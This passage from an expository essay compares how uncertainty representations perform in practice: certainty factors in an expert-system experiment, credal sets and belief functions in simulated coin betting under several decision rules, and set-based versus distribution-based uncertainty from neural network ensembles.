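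Vaughan and colleagues traced these errors to the inputs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the EMYCIN group's numbers for the two kinds of conflicting readings averaged 0.81 and 0.59, and the PROSPECTOR group's averaged 0.80 and 0.71. The other groups' averages lay between 0.33 and 0.50. During training, however, the EMYCIN and PROSPECTOR groups had guessed "malfunction" in such cases no more often than the others, so they knew the right answer but couldn't find numbers that made their systems produce it.

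The arithmetic of the task suggests why. One high reading multiplies the odds of a malfunction by 2.25, but a second multiplies them by another 36. A system that treated the readings as independent evidence, each multiplying the odds by 2.25, would put the probability of a malfunction at only 0.36 when both were high. Raising the factors would correct that estimate but make the estimate for conflicting readings worse. EMYCIN and PROSPECTOR allow separate rules for combinations of readings, but systems with explicit rules for conflicting readings were generally less accurate than those without. The simplified probability method avoided the problem by using the frequency of malfunctions under each of the four combinations of readings.

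Certainty factors may therefore have done well with the loans because each fact about a company contributed independently, and badly with the machine because the two readings interacted. At least one person built a very accurate system with each method, so no method made success impossible. The volunteers didn't rate any method significantly easier to use than another.

### Betting on a coin of unknown bias

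Simulations avoid the problem of people's inputs, because every simulated player can get the same data. In *Making decisions with evidential probability and objective Bayesian calibration inductive logics*, Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis (2023) simulated players who bet on a coin without knowing its chance of heads. In each round, a player watches four tosses and may bet on a fifth at a price δ, drawn at random between 0 and 1. If the chance of heads is p, a bet on heads earns p − δ on average, a bet on tails earns δ − p, and abstaining earns nothing. Radzvilas and colleagues ran 1,000 tests of 1,000 rounds each for each of five coins, whose chances of heads ranged from 0.1 to 0.9.

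The benchmark player is a Bayesian who initially considers every bias equally likely. After k heads in n tosses, her probability of heads is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The other players calculate a confidence interval for the chance of heads and treat it as a range of probabilities, an approach that follows the philosophers Henry Kyburg and Jon Williamson. These players all have the same intervals and differ only in their decision rules. The scores below measure how closely a player's bets over the first 250 rounds matched those of someone who knew the coin's bias, with 100 as a perfect match:

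| Decision rule | 99% intervals | 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Hurwicz mixture, α of ¼ or ½ | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| Minimax regret | 96.9 | 97.6 |
| Interval dominance, with random choice among permitted acts | 96.9 | 97.6 |
| Hurwicz mixture, α of ¾ | 95.2 | 96.3 |
| Γ-maximin | 90.3 | 92.4 |

The Bayesian scored 99.8. The Γ-maximin player fell behind because she abstained whenever the price lay inside her interval. With a fair coin, she sat out 35 of the 250 rounds when using 99% intervals, but only 10 when using the much narrower 50% intervals. The two Hurwicz players at the top of the table never abstain. Their rule implies that they bet on heads if the price is below the midpoint of the interval and on tails if it is above, so they act like someone with a single probability.

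Radzvilas and colleagues report that E-admissibility did as well as these Hurwicz players, but this result is doubtful. By their definition, E-admissibility permits both bets whenever the price lies inside the interval, and a player chooses at random when several acts are permitted. Yet their published counts show that the E-admissibility player never chose at random, so the simulation must have used some narrower rule.

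The game also favours players who are willing to bet. Even a small sample gives some information about the coin, so a player who bets on that information usually makes money. Radzvilas and colleagues note that abstaining would pay more in a game with a higher guaranteed return, though the other players would then change their behaviour too.

The study held the calculus nearly constant and varied the decision rule. *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions* (Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues, 2024) did the reverse. In earlier work with the same game, the same researchers had found that a wide credal set represents ignorance well but responds slowly to evidence and so leads to worse bets, a trade-off they call the Ambiguity Dilemma. The 2024 study tested whether belief functions avoid it. There was some reason to hope they would, because from the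 same starting point Dempster's rule always gives a range at least as narrow as the one produced by updating every distribution in a set.

Both kinds of player started with a probability of heads between 0.01 and 0.99. After 24 heads in 25 tosses, the credal set runs from 0.2 to 0.984 and the belief function from about 0.206 to 0.976, while the Bayesian's probability is about 0.93. If the price is 0.55, the Bayesian and a Hurwicz player with an α of ¼ bet on heads, while players who follow Γ-maximin or minimax regret abstain. A player who uses the maximum-entropy probability, which is still 0.5, bets on tails.

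The slightly narrower range made no detectable difference. These are averages per 1,000 rounds for a coin with a 90% chance of heads:

| Decision rule | Credal set | Belief function |
|---|---|---|
| Hurwicz mixture, α of ¼: bets on heads | 868.6 | 868.4 |
| Maximum entropy: bets on heads | 834.8 | 834.9 |
| Γ-maximin: rounds without a bet | 76.7 | 75.7 |

Someone who knew the bias would bet on heads about 900 times, and the Bayesian did so 898.9 times on average. Changing the decision rule affected the results far more than replacing a credal set with a belief function.

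A little algebra shows why even the best of these players lagged behind. After k heads in n tosses, the credal set runs from (k + 1)/(n + 100) to (k + 99)/(n + 100), and its midpoint is (k + 50)/(n + 100). The Hurwicz player with an α of ¼ bets by that midpoint. In this game she therefore makes exactly the same bets as a Bayesian whose prior is equivalent to having already seen 50 heads in 100 tosses. She set out to represent ignorance, but she bets like someone who starts with a strong opinion that the coin is fair.

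How much the player loses by holding that opinion depends on the coin. Because every price is equally likely, a player who acts on a probability q when the true chance is p earns (p − q)² less per round, on average, than one who knows p. This is the quadratic penalty again. After 100 tosses of the coin with a 90% chance of heads, the Hurwicz player's expected shortfall is about 0.04 per round, out of a possible profit of 0.41. The benchmark Bayesian's is about 0.001. The Hurwicz player does slightly better than the Bayesian with a fair coin, but four of the five coins were biased. Radzvilas and colleagues also stress that many Bayesians with other priors would lose to the belief-function players.

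Cautious rules didn't reliably prevent losses either. Radzvilas and colleagues counted how often each player's running total was negative. Γ-maximin players had negative totals more often than those who used minimax regret or a Hurwicz mixture with an α of ¾, because they skipped profitable bets and so had smaller winnings to offset unlucky losses. Interval dominance did worst by a large margin. When it permitted all three acts, the player chose one at random and so often bet on the wrong side. Replacing the random choice with an optimistic tie-breaker improved the results considerably, so much of the poor performance came from the random choice and not from interval dominance.

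### One set of neural networks, two representations

Machine learning researchers face a similar choice of calculus. A neural network that classifies images gives each class a probability, but these probabilities don't show how much the network failed to learn in training. To estimate that, researchers often train several networks, or sample several versions of one, and see how far the predictions differ. They can then treat the predictions as equally likely to be right, which gives a probability distribution over probabilities, or keep only the lowest and highest probability for each class, which gives a credal set.

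Suppose ten networks predict whether a road is icy. If nine give ice a probability of 0.05 and one gives 0.6, the average is 0.105, and someone who maximises expected utility drives. If five give 0.05 and five give 0.6, the average is 0.325, and she takes the train. The credal set doesn't record how many networks made each prediction, so it runs from 0.05 to 0.6 in both cases, and a Γ-maximin chooser takes the train both times.

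Earlier comparisons of set-based and distribution-based representations usually involved different networks, so a better result could have come from the network rather than the representation. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, removed this problem by building both representations from the same predictions. They used six underlying models and 14 benchmarks, with ten runs of each configuration.

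They reduced each representation to a single number for the amount of uncertainty, instead of giving the systems acts and utilities. They used three measures for distributions and three for credal sets, and tested the numbers on two tasks. In selective prediction, the system passes its most uncertain cases to a person, and its score depends on its accuracy on the rest. In out-of-distribution detection, the system uses the number to pick out inputs unlike those in its training data.

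Neither representation was better with every measure, and measures of the same representation often behaved quite differently. The differences between representations were clearer in the detection task than in selective prediction.

Two measures of the uncertainty in a credal set can rank the same cases differently. Suppose the probability of a tumour lies between 0.4 and 0.6 for one scan and between 0.01 and 0.15 for another. One measure is the width of the range, which is 0.2 for the first scan and 0.14 for the second, so the first is more uncertain. Another is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the set. This is only 0.03 bits for the first scan, because every probability in its range is close to one half, but 0.53 bits for the second. A doctor who has time to check only the more uncertain scan would check the first using width and the second using the entropy difference.

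The measure determines which cases go to the doctor, so it acts as a decision rule. As with the simulated bettors, an experimenter who changes only the representation still has to choose a rule, and which representation does best can depend on that choice. The usual score for selective prediction adds another convention by averaging accuracy over every possible referral rate. A clinic whose doctors can check one scan in twenty needs accurate results at that rate, and the representation with the better average may not provide them.
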